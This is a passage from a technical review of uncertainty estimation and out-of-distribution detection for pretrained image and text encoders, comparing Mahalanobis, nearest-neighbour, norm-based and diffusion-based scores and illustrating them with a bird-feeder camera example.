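| ImageNet-R | 74.3% | 0.782 | 0.783 |
| ImageNet-C | 46.8% | 0.734 | 0.721 |

The head lost its whole advantage on the renditions, even though CLIP was more accurate on them than on ordinary photographs. Zhou and colleagues found that the head tended to rate cartoons as uncertain whether or not CLIP had recognized them.

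More varied training data can help. The probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* did well on every kind of falsehood when trained on all of them, and *DRIFT* (2026) reports strong and stable results for a detector trained on four sets of questions together. But both were tested on kinds of data included in their training. Shelmanov and colleagues made a stricter comparison by adding every subject except the tested one to the training data. This raised the AUPR by at most 0.02, perhaps because the head had already learned from the biographies most of what it could learn from the other subjects.

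Another option is to adapt the score to unlabelled test data. Zhou and colleagues keep a running description of the distribution of CLIP's vectors and give their head each picture's position in that distribution. Their method reached an AUROC of 0.905 on ImageNet-R and 0.863 on ImageNet-C. Adding an existing adaptation method to ViLU raised its AUROC to 0.841 and 0.805 on the same datasets. The nature reserve could do the same with its unlabelled seabird photographs, but the scores would then depend on which photographs it had already processed.

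## Flagging an input as unfamiliar

The nature reserve may also want an alert when its camera records something new, such as a species the encoder never trained on. This requires a score that is higher for unfamiliar photographs than for familiar ones, regardless of how clear the photographs are. Some of the scores that sort unseen photographs best do this poorly.

### Sorting and flagging have different winners

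Kirchhof and colleagues tested the flagging of unfamiliar inputs with the models from their 2023 comparison. They mixed pictures of birds, cars or products with an equal number of ImageNet pictures, and computed the AUROC with the birds, cars or products as the positive cases.

The methods ranked differently at flagging than at sorting unseen pictures. Loss prediction and MCInfoNCE had been the best at sorting, but methods like these, which directly predict a loss or a spread, were comparatively weak at flagging. The ordinary classifier's entropy and the length of InfoNCE's vectors were good at flagging, although they had failed at sorting. Vector length alone reached an AUROC of 0.73 when shorter vectors were treated as more uncertain. SNGP was good at both tasks.

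The variance of a predicted distribution can still flag unfamiliar images in some settings. *Unveiling the Potential of Probabilistic Embeddings in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) trained encoders on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images from outside that dataset, including textures and scenes. The variance sometimes matched or beat detectors that use class labels. Textures and scenes are probably further from CIFAR-10's ten classes than birds and cars are from ImageNet.

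Kirchhof and colleagues found that HET-XL and SNGP did well on equal mixtures of ImageNet and unseen pictures, where R-AUROC depends mostly on flagging, because they could both flag and sort. Flagging helps less when unfamiliar pictures are rare. In the earlier example with equal halves, a score that only separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures had an R-AUROC of 0.74. With the same error rates but only 1% unfamiliar pictures, that falls to about 0.52. At a feeder where new species are rare, a flag for unfamiliar birds would therefore catch few of the encoder's errors.

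### Why unfamiliar pictures often have shorter vectors

InfoNCE's loss uses only the direction of each vector, so training sets no target for its length. ImageNet pictures still ended up with longer vectors than the pictures of birds, cars and products. Kirchhof and colleagues explain that encoders give a picture a shorter vector when it contains fewer of the features they have learned.

The vector's length also affects class entropy. A classifier computes each class's raw score as a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, so a shorter vector makes the raw scores more alike. If the raw scores for wren and dunnock are 4 and 0, the probability of wren is 98% and the entropy is 0.09. Ignoring any constant terms, a vector with the same direction and a quarter of the length gives raw scores of 1 and 0, a probability of 73% and an entropy of 0.58.

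Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, describe how training could produce this effect in encoders that compare vectors by their angle. Stretching a vector doesn't change its angle to any other vector. The training step that most improves the angle is therefore perpendicular to the vector, and by Pythagoras' theorem a perpendicular step of size s changes the length from ‖z‖ to

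‖z′‖ = √(‖z‖² + s²).

For example, the vector (3, 0) becomes (3, 1) after a step of (0, 1), and its length grows from 3 to 3.16. Features that occur often in the training data go through many such steps, so their vectors become longer. In a simulation with four classes of unequal frequency, the most common classes had the longest vectors on average.

The proof assumes that training moves each vector directly, whereas real training changes weights that all pictures share. Experiments with real encoders still agree with its conclusion. Draganov and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-10 with two methods that use no labels. New CIFAR-10 pictures had slightly shorter vectors than the training pictures, and CIFAR-100 pictures had much shorter ones. Swapping the two datasets gave the same pattern.

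Vector length is still an unreliable sign that a picture is unfamiliar. It also reflects how accurately a model classifies familiar pictures, so a short vector may come from a familiar picture that is hard to classify. Müller and Hein (2025) add in *Mahalanobis++* that unfamiliar pictures do not have shorter vectors in some networks, and that the earlier evidence came mostly from simple networks with very long training.

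### Two explanations for an AUROC of 0.503

The uncertainty head from *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* sorted pictures well on most unseen datasets, but it could not flag those pictures as unfamiliar. When Kirchhof and colleagues used its scores to distinguish pretraining pictures from pictures in unseen datasets, the AUROC was 0.503, varying by 0.004 between training runs.

They consider it an advantage that the head does not respond to unfamiliarity. The head is meant for unseen datasets, where every picture is unfamiliar, and they argue that such a response would mask differences in ambiguity. This is only partly convincing, because raising every picture's score equally would not change the ranking. Unfamiliarity can interfere only if it varies from picture to picture. But if the seabirds least like the training data are also the ones the encoder most often misplaces, a score that responds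 to unfamiliarity would rank the errors better.

Kirchhof and colleagues conclude from the result that the head measures aleatoric uncertainty, cleanly separated from epistemic uncertainty. The head's response to blur and to pictures that people find ambiguous supports the claim that it measures aleatoric uncertainty, but doesn't show that it responds to nothing else.

A simpler explanation is that the head never learned to detect unfamiliar pictures. It learned to rank the classifier's losses on ImageNet-21k, where every picture was familiar, so it was never trained to give unfamiliar ones higher scores. Those losses reflected epistemic as well as aleatoric uncertainty, because the classifier can have a high loss on a class it saw few examples of. The head may therefore have learned some epistemic uncertainty about rare classes while remaining unable to flag new ones.

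The test can't show which of these explanations is correct. ImageNet-21k contains many birds and vehicles, so some of the "unseen" pictures may have been fairly familiar. If the unseen datasets also contain clearer pictures on average, their clarity could have cancelled out a small increase in uncertainty from unfamiliarity. A better test would compare equally clear pictures from classes that were common, rare or absent in the training data.

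### Formulas for separating the two uncertainties

A clean separation requires one score that responds only to ambiguity and another that responds only to a lack of knowledge. Mucsányi and colleagues tested whether existing formulas provide such a pair. The most common formula applies to methods that make several predictions for each picture, such as ensembles. It uses the average entropy of the individual predictions as the aleatoric part and their disagreement as the epistemic part.

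Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods of this kind on ImageNet. In all of them, the two parts ranked the pictures in much the same order, with a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable, since ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous pictures and models learn less about them. But the researchers estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

Two separate methods made a better pair. A version of the Mahalanobis score, which measures distance from the training data, was the best at flagging unfamiliar inputs and had almost no correlation with disagreement among human annotators. The entropy of an ordinary classifier correlated with that disagreement. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.15. With such a pair, the reserve could send clear photographs of unfamiliar birds to an ornithologist and discard blurred photographs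 of familiar ones.

However, the "unfamiliar" pictures in this test were ImageNet pictures with artificial damage, such as blur or noise. Damage also removes information, so the test partly measures aleatoric uncertainty, and a good result doesn't prove that a score can detect a new species. The Mahalanobis method had an unfair advantage because it was tuned on the same types of damage at the same strength. Its lead disappeared when the damage was one level stronger.

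The same experiments show that the scores can still separate a classifier's mistakes from its correct answers on unfamiliar data. At the strongest level of damage, the classifier's accuracy fell below 25%, but every score except Mahalanobis separated them almost as well as before. On CIFAR-10, however, the scores deteriorated along with the accuracy.

### Distance to the nearest reference pictures

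A more direct way to detect an unfamiliar picture is to compare its vector with those of a reference set. The reference set determines what "unfamiliar" means. The reserve could use the encoder's training data or last year's photographs from the feeder. With the feeder photographs, a heron would be unfamiliar even if the encoder had trained on thousands of herons.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use the distance to the k-th nearest reference picture:

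1. Compute the vectors of all reference pictures and scale each to length 1.
2. Do the same for the new picture.
3. Find its k-th nearest reference vector and use the distance to it as the score.
4. Flag the picture if the score exceeds a threshold, which is typically set so that 95% of familiar pictures pass.

The method needs no examples of unfamiliar pictures. A larger k makes it less sensitive to stray pictures in the reference set. Suppose the set includes one picture of a heron that visited the feeder last year, and a new heron photograph has distances of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 to its five nearest reference pictures. With k = 1, the score is the smallest distance, 0.1, and the heron passes as familiar. With k = 5, the score is the fifth smallest, 1.0. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 reference pictures, Sun and colleagues used k = 50.

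Recall@1 does not depend on this distance. If the reserve photographs its tern colony, every tern may have another tern as its nearest neighbour in the new dataset, so the representations are reliable. The distance score will still flag all the terns if they are far from every feeder photograph.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis score summarizes the reference set by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. The score of a vector z is

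D(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

which is the square of the distance usually named after Mahalanobis. It counts a deviation as large if the reference data rarely vary in that direction.

Suppose the representation has only two coordinates, one for body size and one for tail length. Each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because larger birds at the feeder usually have longer tails.

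| New bird | z | Ordinary distance from the mean | D(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large body, long tail | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.1 |
| Large body, short tail | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 10 |

Neither the size nor the tail of the second bird is unusual by itself, but the combination is, and the score reflects this.

If the reference pictures have class labels, one can compute a separate mean μ_c for each class c and a single covariance matrix for the variation within classes. The score is then the smallest distance to any class mean:

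D(z) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Sun and colleagues found that the classes in their encoder's representation were not normally distributed. The nearest-neighbour distance does not assume that they are. They compared the two scores on the same CIFAR-10 classifier, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar pictures. On average over five unfamiliar datasets, the nearest-neighbour score missed 29% of unfamiliar pictures and the Mahalanobis score missed 38%. But which score did better depended on the dataset. For house numbers, the Mahalanobis score missed only 9%, compared with 28% for the nearest-neighbour score, while for photographs of places it missed 84%, compared with 48%.

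Vector length causes many of these detection failures. Müller and Hein studied a Swin Transformer, a type of vision model, in which vector length varied far more than the Gaussian assumption allows. Short vectors got low Mahalanobis scores and long ones got high scores, whether or not the pictures were familiar. Many unfamiliar pictures had short vectors, so the method missed them. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the vectors of unfamiliar pictures. For the same reason, the method often fails to flag plain black or single-colour images, even though they should be easy to detect.

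This model accepted 58.2% of the pictures in NINCO, a dataset without ImageNet objects, as familiar. A Vision Transformer with lower classification accuracy accepted only 31.3%. Müller and Hein propose scaling every vector to length 1 before computing the mean and covariance. This improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet models, and the best of them accepted 18.4% of the NINCO pictures.

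Scaling all vectors to the same length also discards any information their lengths contain about familiarity. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) therefore introduces a setting β that controls how far to scale each length toward 1, from no change at β = 0 to a length of exactly 1 at β = 1. The paper chooses β using only measurements of the familiar data, and this often worked better than either extreme.

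### A global and a local detector on frozen encoders

Earlier work suggested that detecting near-OOD images requires class labels or further training of the encoder. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested whether recent encoders need either. They compared two detectors that need only unlabelled reference data, using 59 combinations of a frozen encoder and a task, 51 with images and eight with text.

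The global Mahalanobis score uses a single mean and covariance for the whole reference set, which can go wrong if the data form separate groups. Suppose the wrens are centred on (−3, 0) and the dunnocks on (3, 0), in equal numbers, with a variance of 1 in each direction within each group. The overall mean is then (0, 0), where there are hardly any birds. An unknown bird there gets a global score of 0, lower than the 0.9 of a wren at the centre of its group. The version with class means would give the unknown bird a score of 9.

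The other detector, ReSCOPED, examines the density of the reference data around the new vector. Barkley and colleagues train a small diffusion model, with about 8 million parameters, to remove random noise from the reference vectors. From this model they can estimate s(z), the direction and rate at which the logarithm of the density increases most steeply, and κ(z), which measures how strongly it curves. The detector then computes

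T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

and checks how common this value is in the reference set. A rare value of T, whether high or low, leads to a high score.

For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, T(z) equals ‖z‖²/d. In 100 dimensions, almost all vectors drawn from it have a length close to 10, so T is close to 1. The density is highest at the centre, but T is 0 there, and almost no draws land near it. ReSCOPED would therefore flag a vector at the centre, while its Mahalanobis score would indicate that it is perfectly familiar.

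Training the diffusion model takes two minutes on one graphics processor. With a 4-billion-parameter language model, scoring a prompt adds about 5.4 milliseconds, so a service could reject an unfamiliar request before generating any text.

### The gap between the detectors shrinks with scale

ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 94.3% on the frozen large version of DINOv3, with CIFAR-100 as the reference set and CIFAR-10 as the foreign data. This is close to the results of encoders trained further on labelled reference data. The two datasets have the same resolution and similar subjects, so the task is harder than telling photographs from house numbers.

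Barkley and colleagues also used 200 ImageNet classes as the reference set and tested the detectors on NINCO and SSB-hard, which contain similar pictures of other classes. The table shows the AUROCs for three sizes of DINOv3.

| DINOv3 encoder | SSB-hard, Mahalanobis | SSB-hard, ReSCOPED | NINCO, Mahalanobis | NINCO, ReSCOPED | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.714 | 0.617 | 0.700 | 0.612 | 0.093 |
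| Base | 0.795 | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.838 | 0.037 |
| Large | 0.865 | 0.855 | 0.908 | 0.910 | 0.005 |

Both detectors improved as the encoder got larger, and with the large encoder they performed almost equally well. However, the Mahalanobis score was better with the small encoder and ReSCOPED was better with the base one, so a small gap at one size may be a coincidence, and the evidence for a steady trend is weaker than it appears from the last column.

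The language results are more convincing. Barkley and colleagues averaged each text's hidden states into one vector, using the older model BERT and three sizes of Qwen3. The foreign data were unsupported requests for CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, and texts from other sources for SST, a dataset of film reviews.

| Language model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
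|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

On SST, the Mahalanobis score's lead over ReSCOPED fell from 0.175 with the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.058 and then 0.002 with larger ones. On CLINC150, the two methods were about equal at every Qwen3 size.

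Larger or newer encoders did not improve every result. The Mahalanobis score on SST was higher with BERT than with any Qwen3 model. With CIFAR-10 as the reference set, moving from the small to the large DINOv3 encoder lowered the score's AUROC for house numbers from 0.997 to 0.983 but raised its AUROC for CIFAR-100 from 0.864 to 0.970.

The encoder had probably been trained on pictures similar to the foreign ones in these tests, even though they were unlike those in the reference set. DINOv3's huge training collection almost certainly included animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10. An encoder that has learned to distinguish many kinds of object can place a kind missing from the reference set away from the reference pictures, where even a simple detector will find it. The results are therefore weaker evidence about objects missing from the encoder's own training data.

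*Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) supports this explanation, finding that the breadth of the pretraining data mattered most for distance-based scores. Moving to larger versions of the first DINO encoder raised the paper's summary measure by only 0.01 to 0.03, and MobileNet-V2, which has long vectors but much narrower pretraining, did considerably worse. In the DINOv3 results, however, encoder size clearly mattered too.

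### Signals from intermediate layers

All these scores use the encoder's final output. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether earlier layers contain additional signs that a picture is unfamiliar. For CLIP, it uses MCM, which compares a picture with a caption for each familiar class, converts the similarities into probabilities and flags the picture if the highest probability is low.

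A single intermediate layer rarely did better than the last one. Averaging the scores of several layers, including the last, helped more, usually with three to six layers in total. With ImageNet as the familiar data and a threshold that accepted 95% of it, averaging reduced the average share of unfamiliar images that one CLIP encoder failed to flag from 45.6% to 29.0%. For another CLIP encoder, the average fell from 42.3% to 30.7%, but the share on SUN, a dataset of scenes, rose from 37.4% to 45.6%.

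The gains from combining scores across layers depended on the model. CLIP's layers contain different information but mostly agree on the class, so their scores complement each other. Vision Transformers trained with class labels hardly benefited, and in some larger models, adding too many layers made detection worse.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues choose which layers to combine without using unfamiliar pictures. They compute the combined scores of unlabelled familiar pictures and pick the combination whose scores are most concentrated. This is a heuristic, since a combination that gave every picture the same score would look ideal by this criterion but could not detect unfamiliar pictures.

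### Choosing a detector

The choice of detector may still matter, even though two detectors converge on large encoders. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on convolutional networks trained from scratch and on Vision Transformers trained further on the familiar data. They grouped the foreign datasets by distance from the familiar data.

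Simple scores based on class probabilities were best at finding the classifier's ordinary mistakes, but other scores led at flagging:

| Task | Convolutional networks | Vision Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Find mistakes on familiar data | Class probabilities | Class probabilities |
| Flag near foreign data | Raw class scores | No consistent winner |
| Flag more distant foreign data | Mostly the vector's position relative to class means or decision boundaries | Mostly the part of the vector that the main directions of the familiar data cannot reproduce |

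On small datasets, scaling vectors to length 1 improved the Mahalanobis score in 93% of the comparisons on one convolutional network and 61% of those on Vision Transformers, but the improved score was rarely among the best. On ImageNet, it ranked first in 34% of cases, more often than any other score.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict a shortlist of scores that would suit a new model, using only measurements of how tightly its training vectors cluster by class and how well the clusters align with the classifier's weights. They trained the predictor on one convolutional architecture and applied it to another. Compared with always using the best fixed score, picking the best score from each predicted shortlist reduced the shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80%, but a user without foreign pictures would not know which score on the shortlist to pick. On 47 ImageNet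 models and on the Vision Transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

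## Why unfamiliar inputs can look familiar to a model

A detector can flag a photograph only if its vector or class probabilities differ from those of familiar photographs. Sometimes they don't, because the encoder never learned the feature that distinguishes the new photograph. In other cases the vector does contain this feature, but hundreds of irrelevant features obscure it. A detector that uses class probabilities can also flag a familiar photograph because no single label gets a high probability. Better encoders reduce these errors, but researchers disagree about how many they can eliminate.

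### Detectors notice missing features, not new ones

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis (2022) holds that detectors built on trained networks find unfamiliar images mainly through the absence of known features, and hardly at all through the presence of new ones. A network learns features that help with its training data, so it learns none for patterns that never occur there.

Suppose a classifier scores a photograph for "wren" by counting how many of three learned features it contains, and a detector flags every photograph that scores below 2. The network has no feature for a blue throat, so a blue throat doesn't affect the score or whether the detector flags the photograph.

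| Photograph | Brown back | Short, upright tail | Pale eyebrow | Score for "wren" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wren | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Wren half hidden by the feeder | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown brown bird with a blue throat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown bird like a wren, but with a blue throat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The detector catches the first unknown bird because it lacks two features of a wren. It misses the second, although any birdwatcher would notice its blue throat. It also raises a false alarm for the half-hidden wren. It would miss an unknown bird sitting next to a wren, because the wren supplies all three features.

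The hypothesis fits the finding that unfamiliar pictures often have shorter vectors. But Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) point out in *COSTARR* that studies disagree about this, and that one recent detector relies on unfamiliar pictures having longer vectors. So a lack of known features is probably not the whole explanation.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an extreme example of a missing feature. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify images as aeroplanes, cats or trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. Fur would be enough to separate cats from the other two, so training did not require the network to learn how a cat differs from a dog. When they gave it images of dogs, the resulting vectors overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better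 than chance.

A model is most likely to mistake a new class for a known one when the two are similar. In *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, Lang (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for networks' tendency to make this mistake with high confidence.

An encoder trained on more varied pictures should have more of the features needed to detect out-of-distribution pictures. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that frozen DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, detected such pictures much better than other large pretrained vision models did. Training it further on the 1,000 ImageNet classes made detection worse on three of four out-of-distribution datasets, plausibly because it weakened features that don't help separate those classes.

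### Measuring how much information is missing

Li and colleagues tried to measure how many detection errors come from missing features. They tested two ResNets and two Vision Transformers, all trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar inputs came from Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21k pictures whose classes don't overlap with the 1,000 training classes.

For each network and foreign dataset, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the vectors of familiar and foreign pictures, then tested it on new pictures from both groups. A real detector never has this advantage, because nobody can give it examples of the foreign inputs it will encounter. Even so, the classifier could not fully separate the two groups on the harder datasets. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible and conclude that no detector using these vectors could avoid it.

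That conclusion is too strong, because a linear classifier can only separate groups with a flat boundary. In the earlier example, the unknown species lay midway between the wrens and the dunnocks, so by symmetry every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5 for it. The distance to the nearest group mean can pick out most of these birds. A linear classifier is much more powerful in hundreds of dimensions than in two, so the estimate may be roughly right, but it isn't a strict limit.

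The classifier can also lose information that the encoder captured. Many of the weights it uses to compute a class's raw score are close to zero, because a feature that identifies one class is often irrelevant to another. Rabinowitz and colleagues propose that these small weights suppress features that could reveal an unknown object, an idea they call the attenuation hypothesis.

One illustration compared pictures of a known ImageNet class with unknown pictures that the classifier confidently assigned to the same class. The average raw scores were 8.96 for the known pictures and 8.14 for the unknown ones, which are hard to tell apart. The proposed score also compares the picture's features, both before and after weighting, with the averages for the predicted class, and it averaged 0.65 for the known pictures and 0.37 for the unknown ones. It also improved on earlier methods in tests with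 five network architectures. In these cases, the encoder had represented something unusual about the picture, but the classifier's raw score hardly reflected it.

If the encoder doesn't represent the new feature at all, a detector has to detect it from the picture itself. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, use a type of network whose entire computation for a given picture reduces to a single linear transformation. They compare its weights with the picture. The less the two align, the more of the picture the network's computation leaves unexplained, and the higher the novelty score. They add this score to an ordinary distance from the familiar pictures.

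The combination averaged an AUROC of 0.953 across eight anomaly detection datasets, compared with 0.938 for the best earlier method. Sivaprasad and Fritz also report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies. The two methods also used different encoders, so the novelty score may not explain the whole gain.

### How irrelevant features hide a relevant one

An encoder may represent the blue throat perfectly well and the detector may still miss it. Suppose the representation has d features and that, for familiar photographs, these are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The Mahalanobis score is then simply the sum of squares

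D(z) = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d².

The square of a standard normal variable has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. Familiar photographs therefore have an average score of d, with a standard deviation of √(2d).

Now suppose an unfamiliar photograph differs only in the first feature, which is higher by a on average. The mean of z₁² rises from 1 to 1 + a², so the average score rises from d to d + a². The increase is the same however many features there are, but the spread of the familiar scores grows with √d. The increase, measured in standard deviations, is

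a² / √(2d).

With a = 3, the first feature is three standard deviations above normal, which would be easy to see if we looked at that feature alone. The table shows how well the detector picks up this difference. The last column uses a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of familiar photographs.

| Number of features d | Spread √(2d) | Increase of 9, in spreads | AUROC | Unfamiliar photographs flagged |
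|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.4 | 0.97 | 85% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.86 | 49% |
| 100 | 14.1 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 44.7 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 7.5% |

With 1,000 features, the detector flags unfamiliar photographs hardly more often than familiar ones. The relevant feature is as informative as before, but the random variation in the other 999 features adds up and hides the increase of 9.

Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, prove a general version of this result. If the threshold lies y standard deviations above the average familiar score, then for large d

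share of anomalies flagged − share of normal inputs flagged ≈ a² · e^(−y²/2) / √(4πd).

The difference approaches zero in proportion to 1/√d, so when d is large the detector is close to guessing. For a = 3, d = 1,000 and a 5% false-alarm rate, the formula gives 2.1 percentage points, close to the 2.5 points in the table. The paper prints the anomalies' mean score as 2d + a², but its calculation uses the correct value, d + a².

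The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The normal data follow a Gaussian distribution with independent features of equal variance.
- The anomalies follow the same distribution, except for a shift of fixed size in one direction.
- The detector ranks inputs by their density under the normal distribution and has no information about the direction of the shift.
- The number of features is large, and additional features do not make the shift any larger.

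The last assumption matters most for the argument about larger encoders. If each of the d features shifted by 0.3, the score would rise by 0.09d. That rise is 0.20 standard deviations with ten features and 2.0 with 1,000, the reverse of the two results in the table. Adding features therefore helps detection if enough of them respond to the difference, but hurts it if they only add noise.

Reiss and colleagues found both effects in a small medical dataset with eight measurements per patient. They trained a nearest-neighbour detector on healthy people and tested whether it flagged people with diabetes. As they added measurements in order of relevance, detection improved up to the fourth and got worse with each one after that.

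### Choosing the relevant directions

If irrelevant features cause the errors, removing them should help. Li and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They applied it to the familiar and unfamiliar pictures together, then computed the Mahalanobis score from only the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the highest AUROC.

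This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the Vision Transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the linear classifier trained on both groups. Li and colleagues chose the number of directions using the test results, so the reported gain is somewhat too large. But the directions with the most variation are not necessarily the most informative, so a better selection might have raised the AUROC further.

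The selection did not carry over to other data. On one Vision Transformer, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and the animals and plants of iNaturalist. Methods that try to identify irrelevant directions from the familiar pictures alone improved detection little or not at all on the Vision Transformers, and sometimes made it worse.

Even with a single feature, it helps to know how the foreign data will differ. Li and colleagues describe a case in which familiar values follow a standard normal distribution and foreign values have the same variance but a mean of 2. Ranking values by their distance from the familiar mean gives an AUROC of 0.86, while treating the highest values as the most suspicious gives 0.92. The second ranking is better only because it relies on foreign values being higher, and it would fail if their mean were −2.

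Hoshen (2023), in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, infers from the 1/√d result that any successful detector has to use the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one, even though nobody has specified which one that is. In his example, the anomalies in a collection of bird photographs are birds with very long beaks. The representation must include beak length, but if it also includes species, posture, background and many other attributes, their variation will obscure the difference in beaks. He concludes that no single pretrained representation can suit every anomaly detection task.

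This conclusion follows if the detector gives every attribute equal weight. A user who expects problems with beaks can measure beaks, and Hoshen recommends using such prior knowledge. The principle therefore limits detectors meant to find any kind of anomaly without guidance.

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which foreign distributions matter, whether or not the features are Gaussian. Any useful detector accepts some pictures as familiar, and a foreign dataset could consist entirely of pictures it would accept. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out a detector that works well on the foreign pictures a nature reserve is likely to encounter.

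### Doubt about the label is not unfamiliarity

Class entropy and similar scores measure only how unsure a model is about which known class a picture belongs to. Li and colleagues argue that this is a different question from whether the picture is unfamiliar. Entropy can be high for a familiar picture and low for an unfamiliar one.

Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores can make familiar inputs look unfamiliar, as well as the reverse. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, so more than one label is correct and a classifier should be uncertain. Uncertainty scores separated these familiar pictures from the unfamiliar ones in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Li and colleagues made the comparison hard on purpose by using an especially ambiguous part of the familiar data, but such pictures are common in ordinary use.

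The scores could not distinguish the "striped" class of the Textures dataset from familiar pictures at all. Li and colleagues present this class as an example of failure, so it isn't representative of the whole dataset. Their broader test covers 14 networks and three datasets of unfamiliar pictures. When the threshold on the highest class probability was set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the networks also accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average.

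Such figures are easy to misread, as a language example shows. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained on sentence pairs to judge whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their unfamiliar data came from SNLI, whose sentences are drawn from image captions. The threshold accepted 95.6% of these pairs, about the same as a random score would. However, SNLI uses the same three categories, so the model may well have classified most of the pairs correctly. Its confidence would then be a poor way to detect unfamiliar sentences but a reasonable guide to whether its answers can be trusted.

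Epistemic uncertainty, estimated from the disagreement between several plausible models, does not reliably avoid this confusion. The models still predict the known labels, and as the familiar training data grow, their predictions converge, even for foreign pictures. When Li and colleagues tested this on a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, its ability to detect foreign pictures declined toward that of a single model as the training data grew. They varied only the last layer on top of a fixed encoder, so the test is weak evidence about ensembles of separately trained encoders.

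Adding a class for "anything else" addresses the right question, but the model needs training examples for that class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but often failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

Outlier exposure, a related method, trains a classifier to give all known classes equal probability on pictures that belong to none of them. In a test on CIFAR-10, it improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. A bird-feeder model trained this way might be better at flagging an unfamiliar parakeet but worse at recognizing a familiar wren in fog.

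### Whether larger encoders solve the problem

Li and colleagues also tested whether these errors disappear with scale, using twelve models of different sizes. Even with the largest, the ViT-G/14 version of DINOv2, the linear classifier trained on both groups had an error above 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best of six practical scores did worse. Selecting the directions using knowledge of the foreign data recovered much of the difference. Li and colleagues conclude that networks acquire the missing features very slowly as they grow, and that scaling alone will not be enough. Hoshen reaches a similar conclusion from the no-free-lunch principle.

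Barkley and colleagues tested something different from the other study. Their results look more encouraging, since their simple detectors performed much better with the large version of DINOv3 than with the small one.

| | Li and colleagues | Barkley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest image encoder | DINOv2, ViT-G/14 | DINOv3, ViT-L |
| Familiar data in the hardest tests | 1,000 ImageNet classes | 200 ImageNet classes |
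| Similar foreign data | ImageNet-OOD | SSB-hard and NINCO |
| Detectors | Six scores, several based on class scores | Mahalanobis with a single mean, and ReSCOPED |
| Classifier trained on both groups | Yes | No |
| Result with the largest encoder | More than 5% error even for that classifier | Mahalanobis AUROC of 0.865 and 0.908 |

These results are consistent, because an AUROC of 0.865 is low enough to allow the errors that Li and colleagues describe. Without a classifier trained on both groups, we cannot tell how many of these errors come from missing features and how many from irrelevant ones.

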